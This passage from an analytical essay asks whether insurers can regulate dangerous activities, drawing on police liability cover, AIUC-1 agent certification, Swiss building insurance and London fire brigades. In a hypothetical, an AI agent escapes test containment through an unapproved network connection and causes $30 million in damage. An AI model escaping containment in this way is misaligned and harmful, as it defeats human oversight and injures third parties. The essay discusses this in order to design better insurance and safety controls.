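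Logue doesn't conclude that every state should give insurers this protection. If a policy covered all the harm, the insurer would already have to pay for whatever damage resulted from a careless inspection, and the threat of a lawsuit would give it no further reason to be careful. But suppose the policy limit is $50 million, an escaped agent does $200 million of damage, and the developer can't pay the other $150 million. The insurer would have a financial reason to inspect only well enough to protect its own $50 million. Liability for negligent inspection would give it a reason to try to prevent the rest of the damage too, though it might respond by raising premiums or by not inspecting at all.

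### Police departments and the insurers that pay for them

When US police officers injure or wrongly arrest someone, their city almost always pays the damages, and many cities buy liability insurance to cover them. In a 2016 summary of his research for the CLS Blue Sky Blog, John Rappaport wrote that these policies often cover even intentional acts such as assault and discrimination. The insurer has no authority over police officers, and the city council that buys the policy often has trouble controlling the department.

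*How Private Insurers Regulate Public Police* (Rappaport, 2017) describes insurers that got police departments to rewrite their policies on the use of force and strip searches, change their training and even fire officers. Carrier Management (2016) reports that some insurers threatened not to renew a city's coverage unless it removed a problem officer. Insurers also supplied training videos and helped pay for simulators.

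Rappaport's qualitative evidence shows that insurers asked for changes and that some police departments made them, but not how many injuries this prevented. Insurance also protects a city from the cost of misconduct, and in an interview with the University of Chicago Law School, Rappaport left open whether insurers' efforts make up for that.

A police department that doesn't satisfy its insurer can lose its coverage and close, as happened in two small towns. In Sorrento, Louisiana, the insurer canceled the department's coverage because, its representative said, "the things we required them to do, they didn't do." One lawsuit could then have bankrupted the town, and the department closed within a month, according to Priceonomics. Maywood, California, lost its liability insurance in 2010 after a series of misconduct suits and eventually closed its police department, according to Law360's *When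 Cops Get Sued, Can Insurers Force Reforms?*

Maywood's last police chief had already made some of the changes the city's insurer wanted. He told Law360 that after the county sheriff took over, residents complained of worse policing and much longer response times. He was not a neutral witness, since he had lost his department. But the insurer had no reason to take slow responses into account, because its concern was lawsuits, and it stopped paying for those in Maywood when it withdrew.

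An insurer's threat to withdraw coverage works best on a town that can't afford to be sued. Large cities tend to insure themselves, according to the LPE Project, and many smaller ones share their losses through a public risk pool. About 30 per cent of mid-sized cities buy coverage directly from commercial insurers.

*Municipal Liability Insurance as Police Oversight* (Clark, 2026) examines Vallejo, California, a city that left its liability insurance pool. Vallejo's contributions had been based mainly on its payroll, so a badly run police department cost it little more than a good one. By 2017 its liabilities had reached 266 per cent of the expected level, and the pool's directors voted to raise the amount Vallejo would pay toward each claim from $500,000 to $2.5 million. The city left in July 2018 for market-based cover with a $2 million deductible, and its yearly contribution rose from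 about $392,000 to $853,000. It also appointed a risk manager.

Clark compared the number of violent crimes that Vallejo's police solved with a prediction based on 893 other California agencies. From the eighth month after the insurance switch, the police solved about 30 more a month than predicted, a gain almost equal to their earlier average of 34. When he ran the same analysis on 248 agencies that had not changed their insurance, only one showed a larger effect. External complaints against Vallejo's officers fell from 34 in 2018 to 11 in 2019.

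This is evidence that a city's insurance can affect what its police do, but it is weak evidence about the effect of coverage conditions. Vallejo's insurance price, deductible, insurer and management all changed at about the same time, and Clark can't separate their effects. Police can also solve more crimes without committing less misconduct. The fall in complaints is a closer measure of misconduct, but it covers two years in one city, and people may complain less for many reasons.

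### Tests and certificates for AI agents

Insurers and start-ups have begun to write their own requirements for AI. The best known are in AIUC-1, a standard that AIUC launched in 2025 for companies that sell AI agents. Lenny Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* describes more than 50 requirements in six areas: safety, security, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and society. They include protection against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the agent in text it reads. The accountability requirements cover logs and human oversight of the agent's actions, according to arc42's *AIUC-1*.

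Schellman, the first auditing firm AIUC accredited, describes how a company gets the certificate. AIUC helps the company fix gaps in its policies and technology. It then tests the agent with thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, looking for problems such as false statements, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An auditor reviews the evidence. AIUC repeats its tests every quarter, and the full audit is annual. AIUC also updates the standard every quarter, according to Sensiba, an auditor with provisional accreditation. The British standards body BSI also offers audits.

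*AIUC-1*, a page on an AI security wiki, lists UiPath (office automation), Intercom (customer service software) and ElevenLabs (synthetic voices) among the certified companies. The quarterly tests examine an agent as customers use it, so they would provide little evidence of how a frontier developer contains an unreleased model.

*Insurance might be the key to making AI secure*, by Trout, Dattani and Kvist, argues that small vendors might accept such requirements because they need insurance to win contracts with large businesses and must adopt the insurer's safeguards to get it. Dattani and Kvist founded AIUC, whose business depends on this claim being true.

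Armilla, another firm that sells AI insurance, also examines systems before covering them. Dawson and Wahl (2026), in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, write that the company considers a model's measured performance, the customer's controls, and outside evidence such as certification to ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. Their article, which Armilla published, doesn't state a passing score or explain how test results affect the price or terms.

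Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has covered AI vendors' performance guarantees since 2018. Testing suits this kind of cover because the vendor promises something measurable, such as an error rate below 5 per cent, and the insurer can use test data to estimate how often the model will miss that target. A guarantee that no agent will escape containment is much harder to test, since an agent that stayed contained in a thousand trials may still escape in the next one.

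### A containment condition in practice

Suppose an insurer offers the developer the $50 million policy with a $1 million deductible from the first example, and adds this invented condition:

> During every agent test, the policyholder will block all connections to outside networks except those on a list the insurer has approved. It will log every attempted connection, store the logs where the agents cannot alter them, and stop the test within 15 minutes of any connection not on the list.

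Before the policy starts, the insurer could hire a specialist to place a harmless program in the test environment and have it try to get out. During the year, it could ask for samples of the logs and hold unannounced drills to time the developer's response. These checks would catch a misconfigured network or a slow response at night, but not an escape route the specialist didn't know about or a second test environment the developer hadn't mentioned. The developer would still choose which models to test, how many agents to run at once and who watches the alerts.

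In August, a team wants its agents to install tools from an outside software site. Approval would take a week and a release is due, so an engineer opens the connection without asking. An agent escapes through the site and does $30 million of damage to another company. The policy condition is worded precisely enough that the developer can't plausibly deny breaching it. But the insurer can't rescind the policy, because everything the developer said on its application was true at the time.

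The contract could let the insurer refuse the claim if the developer did not wait for approval. The developer would then pay $30 million instead of $1 million, which is a strong reason to wait. But if the developer were nearly bankrupt, the threat would do little to deter it, and the victim might get nothing. A refusal clause also encourages the developer to hide a breach it discovers before any harm occurs.

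A higher deductible would avoid some of these problems. If a breach raised it to $10 million, the developer would pay $10 million, the insurer would pay $20 million, and the victim would be more likely to be paid in full. The insurer could waive the increase for breaches that the developer reported and repaired before an accident. This penalty is milder, but the insurer may be more willing to enforce it against a customer it wants to keep.

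An insurer that approves each connection also helps design the containment. If an agent escaped through an approved connection and did more damage than the policy and the developer could pay for, the victims might sue the insurer for negligent inspection. The insurer could reduce this risk by letting the developer choose the connections, but the condition would then restrict very little.

### Checklists and conflicts of interest

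One objection to conditions is that they reward paperwork. ICS met its insurer's requirement on paper, and Zeltser warns that documents alone can satisfy some of AIUC-1's safety and society requirements. AIUC-1 also doesn't define an AI agent, so a vendor decides which of its products to submit and which tools and data to include. The vendor could certify its most cautious agent and advertise the certificate alongside its other agents.

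Supporters of insurance reply that an insurer can test what a system does instead of asking about it. Trout points out that cyber insurers used to rely on long annual questionnaires but have begun to scan their customers' systems continuously. He also thinks AI insurers should require a robust security standard before they issue any policy, as cyber insurers now do with multi-factor authentication. Even a crude checklist can help if its items are known to work. But there is much less experience with containing AI agents, so a developer might meet every item and still be unsafe.

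The other objection is that AIUC has a conflict of interest, because it writes the standard, helps applicants prepare, tests their agents, issues the certificates and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to credit rating agencies, which were paid by the companies they rated. That arrangement contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. The outside auditors don't fully solve the problem, since AIUC accredits them and the vendor chooses among them.

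AIUC's founders reply that lax certification would cost them money, because they would bear losses on the agents they certify. Logue approvingly quotes the economist Victor Goldberg, who made a similar case for combining inspection with insurance because the inspector's pay then depends on whether the inspection works. An auditor with no stake in the losses risks only its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit.

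The more of the loss AIUC itself would bear, the better this answers the objection. If other insurers carried most of the loss while AIUC earned a fee on every sale, AIUC would still gain from certifying more agents. AIUC also pays no claims on a certified agent whose vendor buys insurance elsewhere or not at all. A business choosing between two certified agents would therefore learn more from the certificate if it knew which ones AIUC had insured, and for how much.

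## Why would an insurer spend its own money on a developer's safety?

An insurer can pay for safety work directly, as well as offering discounts for it or requiring it as a condition of coverage. It could send engineers to look for gaps in a developer's containment, or give the developer a grant for monitoring equipment. It could also fund research that every developer can use, such as better tests of whether agents can escape, or campaign for a law requiring all developers to contain their agents. Insurers call this loss prevention, meaning work that makes losses rarer or smaller.

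If an insurer buys monitoring equipment for one developer, it benefits from the lower risk for as long as it covers that developer. If it pays for research, or for a campaign to require containment by law, competing insurers benefit too. A campaign can still be a cheap way to improve safety, because the law would make all developers pay for their own containment, including those without insurance.

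But the insurer doesn't decide whether the law passes. In France, towns draw up the plans that determine where people can build. Banning construction in flood-prone areas would mainly benefit insurers and would lower the value of residents' land. *State Intervention on the Market for Natural Damage Insurance in Europe* (von Ungern-Sternberg, 2003) calls progress "exceedingly slow."

### Reasons to pay

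Once an insurer has set the premium for the year, it keeps whatever it saves on claims, and in later years the lower losses help it compete on price. Trout adds that large companies often buy insurance partly for the safety services that come with it, so an insurer that offered none might lose their business.

Offering help can also show an insurer which clients are careful. A developer that lets the insurer's engineers into its test environment probably has less to hide than one that refuses. Trout cites a study of US car insurance by Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman, in which drivers could let their insurer monitor them in exchange for a possible discount. Safer drivers were more likely to agree, and those who agreed then became 30 per cent safer. But the discount gave them a reason to drive carefully, so the study can't show what monitoring alone would have achieved.

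An insurer might spend heavily on a frontier developer's safety because dealing with one large company costs less than dealing with hundreds of small ones, and a single large claim can badly hurt the insurer's results for the year. People in the industry told Trout that insurers give disproportionate attention to policies with limits above about $100 million.

### When the client might leave

Suppose an insurer is considering a $3 million monitoring tool for one developer. The tool would reduce the insurer's expected payouts by $2 million a year for three years. The table shows what the insurer would save on average in three situations, ignoring interest.

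| Situation | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total saving | Result after paying $3 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The client stays and the insurer keeps all the savings | $2m | $2m | $2m | $6m | Gains $3m |
| The client has a one-half chance of renewing each year | $2m | $1m | $0.5m | $3.5m | Gains $0.5m |
| The client may leave, and competition gives it half of the later savings | $2m | $0.5m | $0.25m | $2.75m | Loses $0.25m |

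In the last situation, other insurers notice that the developer has become safer and offer it a lower premium. The original insurer has to cut its price to have a chance of keeping the client, so it doesn't buy the tool, even though the tool costs $3 million and would prevent $6 million of losses. To break even, the insurer would need at least a 62 per cent chance of renewal each year.

The insurer could protect itself by requiring the developer to repay $1 million for each remaining year if it left early. This would bring in $1.25 million on average, enough to make the tool worth buying, but the developer would have to accept a higher cost of switching insurers. A three-year policy at a fixed premium would also solve the problem, but few insurers would want to fix the price of a risk that changes so quickly. Even if the developer stayed, the insurer would lose $1 million if a new model made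 the tool obsolete after one year.

The insurer also has no financial reason to prevent harm it wouldn't have to pay for. If it paid for the $15 million containment measure from the earlier example and left the premium unchanged, a $1.5 billion policy limit would cap its saving at $7.5 million a year. The developer would save another $5 million. Their combined saving of $12.5 million is less than the measure costs, so they wouldn't buy it even if they split the bill. The other half of the benefit would go to potential victims, who have no part in the decision.

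With a $50 million limit, the insurer would save just $250,000 a year. It would do better to spend its money preventing smaller, more frequent accidents, such as a customer service agent giving out false information.

A liability insurer can also reduce its payments without preventing any accidents. If $1 million of legal work would save the same $2 million a year as the monitoring tool, the insurer would do better to hire lawyers. Trout considers this the most serious way regulation by insurance can fail. He thinks clearer and stricter liability would help, because it would leave lawyers with less to argue about and make safety improvements a better investment.

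Insurers as a group may benefit if the world stays dangerous, because people then buy more insurance. Avraham and Porat (2023) raise this possibility in *The Dark Side of Insurance* but don't judge whether insurers act on it deliberately. Trout is less worried, since most of what insurers do is already meant to reduce risk. But a client that became safer might decide it no longer needed insurance, which gives an individual insurer a reason to hold back on improving safety.

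### Research that competitors can use

Abraham and Schwarcz argue that competition discourages insurers from investing in loss prevention. Trout explains that competitors can offer lower premiums to the clients an insurer has made safer. Competitors may also benefit without winning clients, as when one insurer's fire prevention protects a neighboring building that another insurer covers. The problem is particularly clear with research, because anyone can use a published result.

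Suppose five insurers each have a fifth of the market, and a $3 million research project would reduce their combined losses by $10 million. An insurer that paid for the project alone would spend $3 million to save $2 million, so it declines. A sole insurer would save the whole $10 million and come out $7 million ahead.

If the five insurers split the cost, each would pay $600,000 and make a net gain of $1.4 million. But an insurer that refused while the other four paid $750,000 each would save $2 million and pay nothing. Each insurer therefore has a reason to let the others pay, and the project may never start. Insurers have sometimes solved this problem by funding a joint body, as they did for crash testing. The project would also go ahead if one insurer had more than 30 per cent of the market, since it could profit even if it paid the full cost.

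In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) claims that these obstacles would disappear for catastrophic AI risks. He expects the potential losses to be so large that insurers would have to pool their money to offer coverage. The pool would have no competitors to copy its research or take its clients, and developers couldn't drop the insurance because it would be compulsory. His argument therefore applies to a market that governments would have to create, and doesn't show how insurers that compete would overcome these obstacles.

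*Internalizing externalities of loss prevention through insurance monopoly* (Hofmann, 2007) supports part of this argument with a theoretical model. When one company's precautions also protect others, each company tends to spend too little on them because it ignores the benefit to the others. In the model, a monopoly insurer can correct this through the premiums it charges, because it covers every company and so takes into account how each one's precautions affect the rest.

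Trout's 2025 article adds a point that weakens his earlier claim. In negligence cases, courts often judge what care is reasonable by what the rest of the industry does. If research produced a better method of containment, developers that were slow to adopt it could become liable for accidents they would not have had to pay for before. An insurer that covered the whole industry would have to pay those claims, so it might prefer that nobody did the research.

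If developers were liable only when they fell below the industry's safety standard, a monopoly insurer would help the weakest developers reach that standard but would have less reason to raise it. Under strict liability, developers pay for the harm they cause however careful they were. The insurer would then pay for an accident whatever the industry standard was, so a better method of containment would save it money. Even then, a regulator might have to stop the insurer from overcharging.

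### Insurers owned by their clients

A mutual is an insurer owned by its policyholders. This gives the insurer and its policyholders more similar interests, according to the legal scholar Henry Hansmann's 1985 comparison of mutuals with investor-owned insurers, which Trout cites. If a mutual paid for the $3 million monitoring tool, competition over the savings would matter less, because any surplus it kept would belong to its members. Members can also judge one another's practices better than an outsider could, and put pressure on careless members.

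According to Trout, nearly all the best-known cases of insurers successfully acting as regulators involve mutuals. He adds that even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective at reducing losses. But careful companies may be more willing to join a mutual, which would make mutuals look more effective than they are.

A mutual could pay for the $3 million research project if its members together bore the $10 million in losses. Its members would still have to agree on what to fund, and a developer that had already solved the problem would gain little from the research and might not want its competitors to catch up. Frontier developers would also have to let a body partly owned by their competitors examine their containment. Because a mutual pays only up to its policy limits, its members could all agree to ignore a measure that mainly protected outsiders from disasters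 with losses above those limits.

### Building insurance in Switzerland and Germany

Switzerland provides some of the best evidence on whether monopoly insurers spend more on prevention. In 19 of its 26 cantons, property owners must insure their buildings against fire and natural disasters with a public monopoly, while in the other seven they buy this insurance from private companies. Trout cites the economist Gebhard Kirchgässner's 2007 study of the Swiss system as evidence that monopoly insurers invest more in reducing losses.

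Von Ungern-Sternberg compared the two systems from 1986 to 1995. The table gives his figures as yearly amounts for a building insured for 1 million Swiss francs.

| | Public monopolies | Private insurers |
|---|---|---|
| Premium | 620 francs | 1,090 francs |
| Spending on prevention | 150 francs | 60 francs |
| Claims | About 330 francs | About 590 francs |

The monopolies spent about a quarter of their premiums on prevention, while the private insurers spent about 6 per cent. The monopolies could afford this partly because they paid no sales commissions and had much lower administrative costs. In an earlier article, *The Limits of Competition* (1996), von Ungern-Sternberg estimated that the monopolies' prices were 70 per cent lower, a larger gap than in the later figures. In both comparisons, the monopolies spent more on prevention and had less damage.

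He warns that it is very difficult to know how much of the difference in claims came from prevention. The cantons with monopolies may have been less exposed to disasters, since several of the cantons with private insurance are in the Alps, where floods and avalanches are a particular danger. The monopolies may also have settled claims less generously. And an insurer may spend more on prevention because it has just had a bad year, which would make prevention look less effective than it is.

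Jarzabkowski, Cacciatori and colleagues (2022), in *Disaster Insurance in Switzerland*, describe what the monopolies pay for. They contribute about 240 million francs a year to the training and equipment of fire brigades, which they also supervise. Another 78 million goes toward improvements when owners rebuild after a disaster, so that the same damage is less likely to happen again. The insurers also run a joint foundation that funds research on topics such as surface-water flooding and stronger building materials. (The same foundation paid for the report.)

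Some of the most useful measures are cheap. One insurer asks developers to put a small rise at the entrance to an underground parking garage so that floodwater doesn't run straight down the ramp. This advice often isn't binding, but in extreme cases an insurer with a monopoly can refuse to cover a building whose owner won't make improvements. Because the owner can't go to another insurer, they have a strong reason to comply.

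The Swiss monopoly insurers charge every building owner in a canton the same rate, regardless of the building's risk, so the premium gives owners no reason to protect their buildings. The flat fees for fuel tanks in Illinois and Indiana have a similar effect. The Swiss insurers rely on grants, advice and fire brigades instead. This suggests that an insurer can still work on prevention when it can't price each client's risk accurately, which would be useful for insuring AI. But the Swiss insurers are public bodies with legal duties, so their spending may reflect those duties as much as the money they save on claims.

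Many German states had similar public monopolies on compulsory building insurance until 1994, when a European directive opened the market to competition. The former monopolies then cut their contributions to prevention by about half. Their spending on sales and administration more than tripled within six years, and premium rates rose by 40 to 80 per cent, depending on the state.

This is stronger evidence than the Swiss comparison because it follows the same insurers before and after the change. It also suggests that an insurer may cut back on prevention even if its customers are unlikely to leave, since about 95 per cent were still with the former monopolies five years later. The insurers may have needed the money for sales staff, or may no longer have felt responsible for prevention once they had to compete. Taxpayers took over most of the cost, so Germany may not have done less prevention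 overall.

### When the developer cuts its own budget

A developer may use an insurer's money to replace some of its own. Suppose it plans to spend $20 million on testing next year, and its insurer offers to fund another $10 million. The developer accepts, but moves $6 million of its own testing budget to a product launch. Total spending on testing rises to $24 million instead of $30 million, so the insurer has paid $10 million for a $4 million increase.

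This could make the program a bad investment for the insurer. Suppose an extra $10 million of testing would save it $15 million in claims. If savings are proportional to the increase in spending, an extra $4 million would save it only $6 million, which is less than it paid for the program. The developer might have a good reason for cutting its own testing, such as not wanting two teams to run the same tests. Outside testers might also find weaknesses that the developer's staff had missed, in which case the program would save the insurer more than $6 million.

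An insurer can write terms into the contract to limit this substitution, but each has a weakness.

| Term | How it might work | What it fails to secure |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | The insurer adds 50 cents for every dollar the developer spends on testing, up to $10 million | Money for new tests only, since the insurer also pays toward tests the developer would have run anyway |
| Baseline budget | The insurer pays $10 million only if the developer spends at least $20 million of its own | An increase over what the developer had planned, or an honest definition of testing |
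| Payment on results | The insurer pays if outside specialists can't get an agent out of the test environment | Protection against escape routes that the specialists don't know about |
| Access to findings | The insurer receives a full report of every test it funds | Any action on the findings, or access to tests outside the program |

With matching, the developer would receive the full $10 million if it kept its own budget at $20 million. If it cut that budget by $6 million, the insurer's payment would fall by $3 million. That would make the cut less attractive, but a developer that badly needed the money elsewhere might still cut.

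A baseline budget is stricter because the developer would lose the whole $10 million if it spent less than it had agreed. But the baseline is hard to choose. A fast-growing developer might already have planned to raise its testing budget to $30 million. It could then keep its own spending at $20 million, take the insurer's $10 million and do no more testing than it had planned. It could also meet the baseline by counting engineers who mostly do other work.

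Paying for results avoids arguments about budgets, but the developer has to fund the work before it knows whether it will be paid. The developer may also focus on passing the specialists' test instead of preventing the escapes that would do the most harm. This would matter less for common failures, such as an agent leaking customer data, because the insurer could pay for a measured fall in incidents.

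Access to findings would help the insurer check whether its money had paid for new tests. But if the findings showed a serious weakness, the developer could still release the model. The insurer would then know about a danger it couldn't fix, and might face a claim itself if it did nothing. The developer could also run its most sensitive tests outside the program to keep the results private.

### What AI insurers have paid for

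Supporters of AI insurance often cite research as a benefit. Trout and colleagues write that insurers make money partly by funding safety research, but the examples they give of jointly funded research come from electricity and cars. They name no insurer that has paid for research or safety tools at a frontier developer, though they say their own firm, AIUC, is developing risk models for AI alongside its standard and audits.

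AIUC can avoid the spillover problem because it can earn money from a standard or an audit even if a competitor benefits from the safer agent. It would be harder to profit from a new method for containing agents if every developer could copy it. An insurer in a competitive market therefore has more reason to fund tests it can sell than research it would have to give away.

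## What happened when insurers took on public dangers?

An insurer can pay for a developer's monitoring tool, but the developer decides how to use it. London's fire insurers avoided this problem for almost two centuries by employing their own firefighters. Other insurers inspected factories and boilers, funded a laboratory to test electrical goods, or paid for crash tests. The insurers' control in these cases ranged from nearly complete to almost none, and the insurers with the most control did not always do the most good.

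### London's company fire brigades

The Great Fire of 1666 destroyed about 13,200 homes in London, and the city's first fire insurance company opened around 1680. It hired Thames boatmen to fight fires, and its competitors did the same. Zurich's *The original firefighters*, an insurer's account of its own industry, explains that putting fires out cost less than paying to rebuild.

The early premiums also rewarded safer construction. According to *The Economics of Fire Protection* (Carlson, 2005), owners paid 2 per cent of a building's rental value if it was brick and 5 per cent if it was wood. But the government had already restricted, in 1667, the kinds of houses Londoners could rebuild, so insurers deserve little credit for the city's change to brick.

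Sillitoe (2022) reviewed the published evidence in *Did Insurance Fire Brigades let uninsured buildings burn?* and found that insurance companies told their fire crews to help at every fire. Daniel Defoe wrote in the 1690s that the firemen worked hard "whether in houses insured or not insured." In 1707, one company paid 23 of its competitors' firemen for helping at a fire. London Fire Brigade's museum pages, *Early insurance brigades*, report "little real evidence" for the popular story that each company's crew fought fires only in buildings that displayed its fire mark, a metal plaque with the company's emblem, and let the others burn.

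The companies had a practical reason to fight fires in uninsured houses too. John Drummond, who chaired the committee that managed their joint brigade, told a parliamentary committee in 1862 that such a fire could spread to an insured house next door.

Crews may not have followed their orders. A magazine claimed in 1840 that firemen in earlier times had often refused to exert themselves for another company's customers. Sillitoe thinks some crews probably stood back or interfered with their rivals, especially in the early eighteenth century. In 1833, the County Fire Office told its brigades outside London not to attend uninsured properties unless someone had agreed to pay the expenses. Sillitoe calls his conclusions tentative because he did not have time to search the insurers' archives.

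A badly designed reward made the crews' rivalry worse. From 1707, the law offered 30 shillings to the first engine to reach a fire, 20 to the second and 10 to the third. Crews raced through the streets and often brought more engines to a fire than the water supply could serve. The legal reward depended only on order of arrival, although the companies themselves paid extra for hard work and bravery.

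Insurers also found it hard to share costs. In 1791, three companies started a joint night patrol to watch for fires. The patrol protected buildings that other companies insured, but none of those companies would join, and the three founders gave up in about 1806.

Ten insurers merged their fire brigades in 1833 because of rising costs. The new London Fire Engine Establishment had 80 firemen and 19 stations, and its superintendent, James Braidwood, introduced formal training. The insurers now paid for most of London's organized firefighting and decided how it worked, including where the stations were.

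Where the stations were probably mattered more to uninsured Londoners than whether a crew ever stood back from a fire. Insurers concentrated their protection on the center of the city and the riverside warehouses, where most of the insured property was. The 1862 committee reported that the insurers did not intend to pay for stations where a fire would cost them little. Their policies covered property rather than lives, and a charity supplied the equipment to rescue people from burning buildings.

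In 1834, the insurers' brigade fought the fire that destroyed the Houses of Parliament, which were uninsured. The companies then warned the government that their engines might have had to go elsewhere if insured property had also been burning. The government replied that government involvement would do little good and might weaken private and parish efforts. But the parishes, which were legally required to keep fire engines, had already let many fall into disrepair. An insurer's grant can similarly replace part of a developer's own safety budget.

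### The Tooley Street fire

In 1861, a warehouse fire in Tooley Street, on the south bank of the Thames, killed Braidwood and cost insurers more than £2 million. According to Carlson, insurers spent £7,988 on firefighting in 1833 and £26,005 in 1865. The Tooley Street losses would have paid for the brigade for about 77 years at the 1865 rate.

The insurers therefore had a strong financial reason to prevent another such fire, but they could not easily raise the money for a larger brigade. Only about £300 million of London's £900 million in insurable property was insured. The owners of the insured property were paying to protect the rest of the city as well, and they alone would bear any increase in premiums. Some insurers reportedly tried to raise premiums by as much as 300 per cent, and merchants protested. Drummond doubted that any increase could survive competition.

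According to London Fire Brigade's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade*, insurance companies asked Parliament after the Tooley Street fire to relieve them of firefighting. A public brigade took over on January 1, 1866.

The insurers wanted someone else to pay for the brigade, so they had reason to emphasize the burden when they testified. But every witness before the committee agreed that the brigade had performed well with its means but was far too small to protect all of London. Carlson and Sillitoe do not estimate how much damage the brigade prevented, so the case is better evidence of what insurers chose to protect than of how effective that protection was.

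### Paying for a brigade that someone else runs

The UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* put London's new fire brigade under the Metropolitan Board of Works, a public authority. The Board hired and dismissed the firemen, set their pay and wrote the rules. Every company that insured property there against fire had to pay the Board £35 a year for each £1 million it insured. On the £300 million of insured property reported in 1862, the charge would have been £10,500, or about 40 per cent of what the insurers' own brigade cost in 1865. The Treasury could contribute up to £10,000 a year, and local ratepayers covered other expenses up to a limit.

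This arrangement stopped insurers from leaving the cost to their competitors, but it also took away their control. Firemen could break into a building or pull it down to stop a fire, and insurers then had to treat the damage as fire damage under their policies. Board officials could inspect the insurers' books to check that they were paying enough. According to Carlson, the insurers watched the brigade closely and recommended changes, such as building more small stations instead of a few large ones, but the Board decided whether to make them.

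Insurers could still pay for a salvage force to rescue insured goods at fires, and the Act required the public brigade to assist it. They set up the London Salvage Corps, using the money they still controlled to protect the property they insured.

Insurers paid a fixed rate on the amount they insured, regardless of how well the brigade performed or how much it spent. In 1909 they were still paying the original rate, which came to about £36,900 on £1,055 million of insurance, according to a newspaper report in Papers Past's *Fire Insurance in London*. A later version of UK Parliament's *Metropolitan Fire Brigade Act 1865* requires insurers to make the same payment to the Greater London Council, which took over in 1965, so the charge lasted about a century.

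Carlson doubts that fire protection improved under the Board, which had a tight budget and made its firemen work longer hours for less generous benefits. The Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank, published her paper, which recommends private fire services. But she reports that the public brigade also took over rescuing people and had to build stations where the insurers had provided none. A comparison based on the property that insurers had protected would miss both changes.

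In New South Wales, Australia, insurers still provide most of the money (73.7 per cent) for the state's two fire services and its State Emergency Service, according to NSW Treasury's *Emergency services funding reform* (2026). The table compares this levy with the two London systems.

| | London before 1866 | London from 1866 | New South Wales in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs the service | The insurers | A public board | State agencies |
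| What insurers pay | Nearly all of their joint brigade's costs | £35 per £1 million insured | 73.7% of the agencies' funding |
| Who else pays | Parishes and volunteers, for their own equipment | The Treasury and ratepayers | Local councils (11.7%) and the state (14.6%) |
| Who bears a rise in costs | The insurers | Mainly ratepayers | Mainly insurance customers |

Insurers pass the levy on to their customers. It adds an average of 18 per cent to premiums for homes and 34 per cent to premiums for businesses, farms and other non-residential property (Crosby 2026, *The hidden tax the next government will have to fix*). People without insurance don't pay the levy but still get help in a fire, as they did in Victorian London. The levy also gives people a reason to buy less insurance or none, which leaves fewer customers to share the cost.

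Under the current shares, the state's own budget provides only A$146,000 of each additional A$1 million the state spends on these services. This could encourage it to spend more than it would if it paid the full cost. According to Crosby, the target for these agencies' budgets has risen roughly 8 per cent a year since 2017–18, but population growth and more frequent disasters have also increased demand, so the rise doesn't prove that the state is overspending.

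The levy slightly encourages prevention because it rises with the premium. An owner who gets a A$100 discount for making a property safer may also save about A$18 in levy. Treasury's proposed replacements would end this saving by charging owners according to the value of their land. But the levy gives insurers no influence over the fire services, and it does little to make owners safer if it leads them to go without insurance.

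The state government passed a property levy in 2017 but shelved it weeks before it was due to start. In April 2026, Treasury published five new options and endorsed none of them. In June, the Insurance Council of Australia (2026), which represents the insurers, estimated that the existing insurance levy would cost policyholders A$1.5 billion in the coming financial year, 66 per cent more than five years earlier. Crosby reports that in November a parliamentary committee recommended ending the funding of emergency services through insurance but could not agree on a replacement. The next government will have to decide after the state election in March 2027.

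### Inspecting mills and boilers

Even without running a fire brigade, an insurer can influence safety by deciding which buildings to cover. The Philadelphia Contributionship, which Benjamin Franklin helped to found in 1752, was America's first fire insurance mutual. Trout and colleagues credit it with encouraging brick construction and better firefighting equipment. In 1781 it stopped insuring houses with trees in front, because the trees got in the way of firefighters. Three years later, owners who wanted to keep their trees founded a rival mutual. The Contributionship couldn't stop owners it refused to cover from finding another insurer.

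Insurers had a better opportunity for this kind of influence with New England's textile mills, which burned often and whose owners could do a lot to prevent fires. Zachariah Allen, a Rhode Island mill owner, improved his mill's fire protection and asked his insurer for a discount. The insurer refused because it charged all mills the same rate, however well protected they were. In 1835, Allen and other owners founded their own mutual insurance company, and similar companies soon followed.

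These factory mutuals inspected mills before and after insuring them and could refuse to cover owners who neglected fire protection. They also returned premiums they did not need for claims or expenses. An owner had to pay for his own pump or water tank, but if the members together had fewer fires, he got some of his premium back. The mill owners therefore kept control of their buildings while accepting rules from an insurer they jointly owned.

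The mutuals encouraged their members to use heavy timber floors, which burned slowly, and later to install automatic sprinklers. Members eventually paid much less for insurance than ordinary insurers would have charged. But the lower premiums don't show how much the inspections reduced fires, because careful owners were more likely to join and the mutuals could turn careless ones away.

Sprinklers further complicate the comparison because they would have limited the damage in a mill whoever insured it. The mutuals can't take credit for all the damage sprinklers prevented, but they probably sped up adoption by testing sprinklers, advising owners which ones to buy and making it expensive to go without them.

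The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in Connecticut in 1866, sold inspection and insurance together. Its trained inspectors could often find the corrosion, cracks or faulty safety valve that made an explosion likely, even when a boiler seemed to work normally. The company spent more on inspections than on claims. It also collected reports of boiler explosions around the country, including boilers it did not insure, so it could learn from far more accidents than any one factory owner would see.

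The owner paid for the inspection through the premium and decided whether to make the repairs. If he refused, the insurer could withdraw its coverage, but it could not shut down the boiler. It also had no influence over owners who never bought a policy.

Almost 40 years after the company's founding, boiler explosions were still a serious danger. In 1905, one at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. Two years later, the state created a board to write boiler rules. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers then issued a model code in 1915, and states and cities gradually adopted it. These laws could bind owners who had no insurance and require manufacturers to build stronger boilers.

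Weil writes that insurers built the inspection regimes behind boiler safety. This is reasonable, since many states came to accept inspections by qualified insurance company staff instead of sending their own inspectors. Insurers did much of the inspecting, and the law extended it to people they could not reach. But explosions also became rarer because of boiler codes, better steel and improved construction, and because many factories replaced their steam engines with electric motors.

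### Underwriters Laboratories

Fire insurers faced a new problem in the late nineteenth century because faulty electrical wiring could start a fire inside a wall. In 1894 they funded a testing laboratory, the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau, which later became Underwriters Laboratories (UL). The laboratory decided which products passed, and manufacturers decided whether to change the ones that failed.

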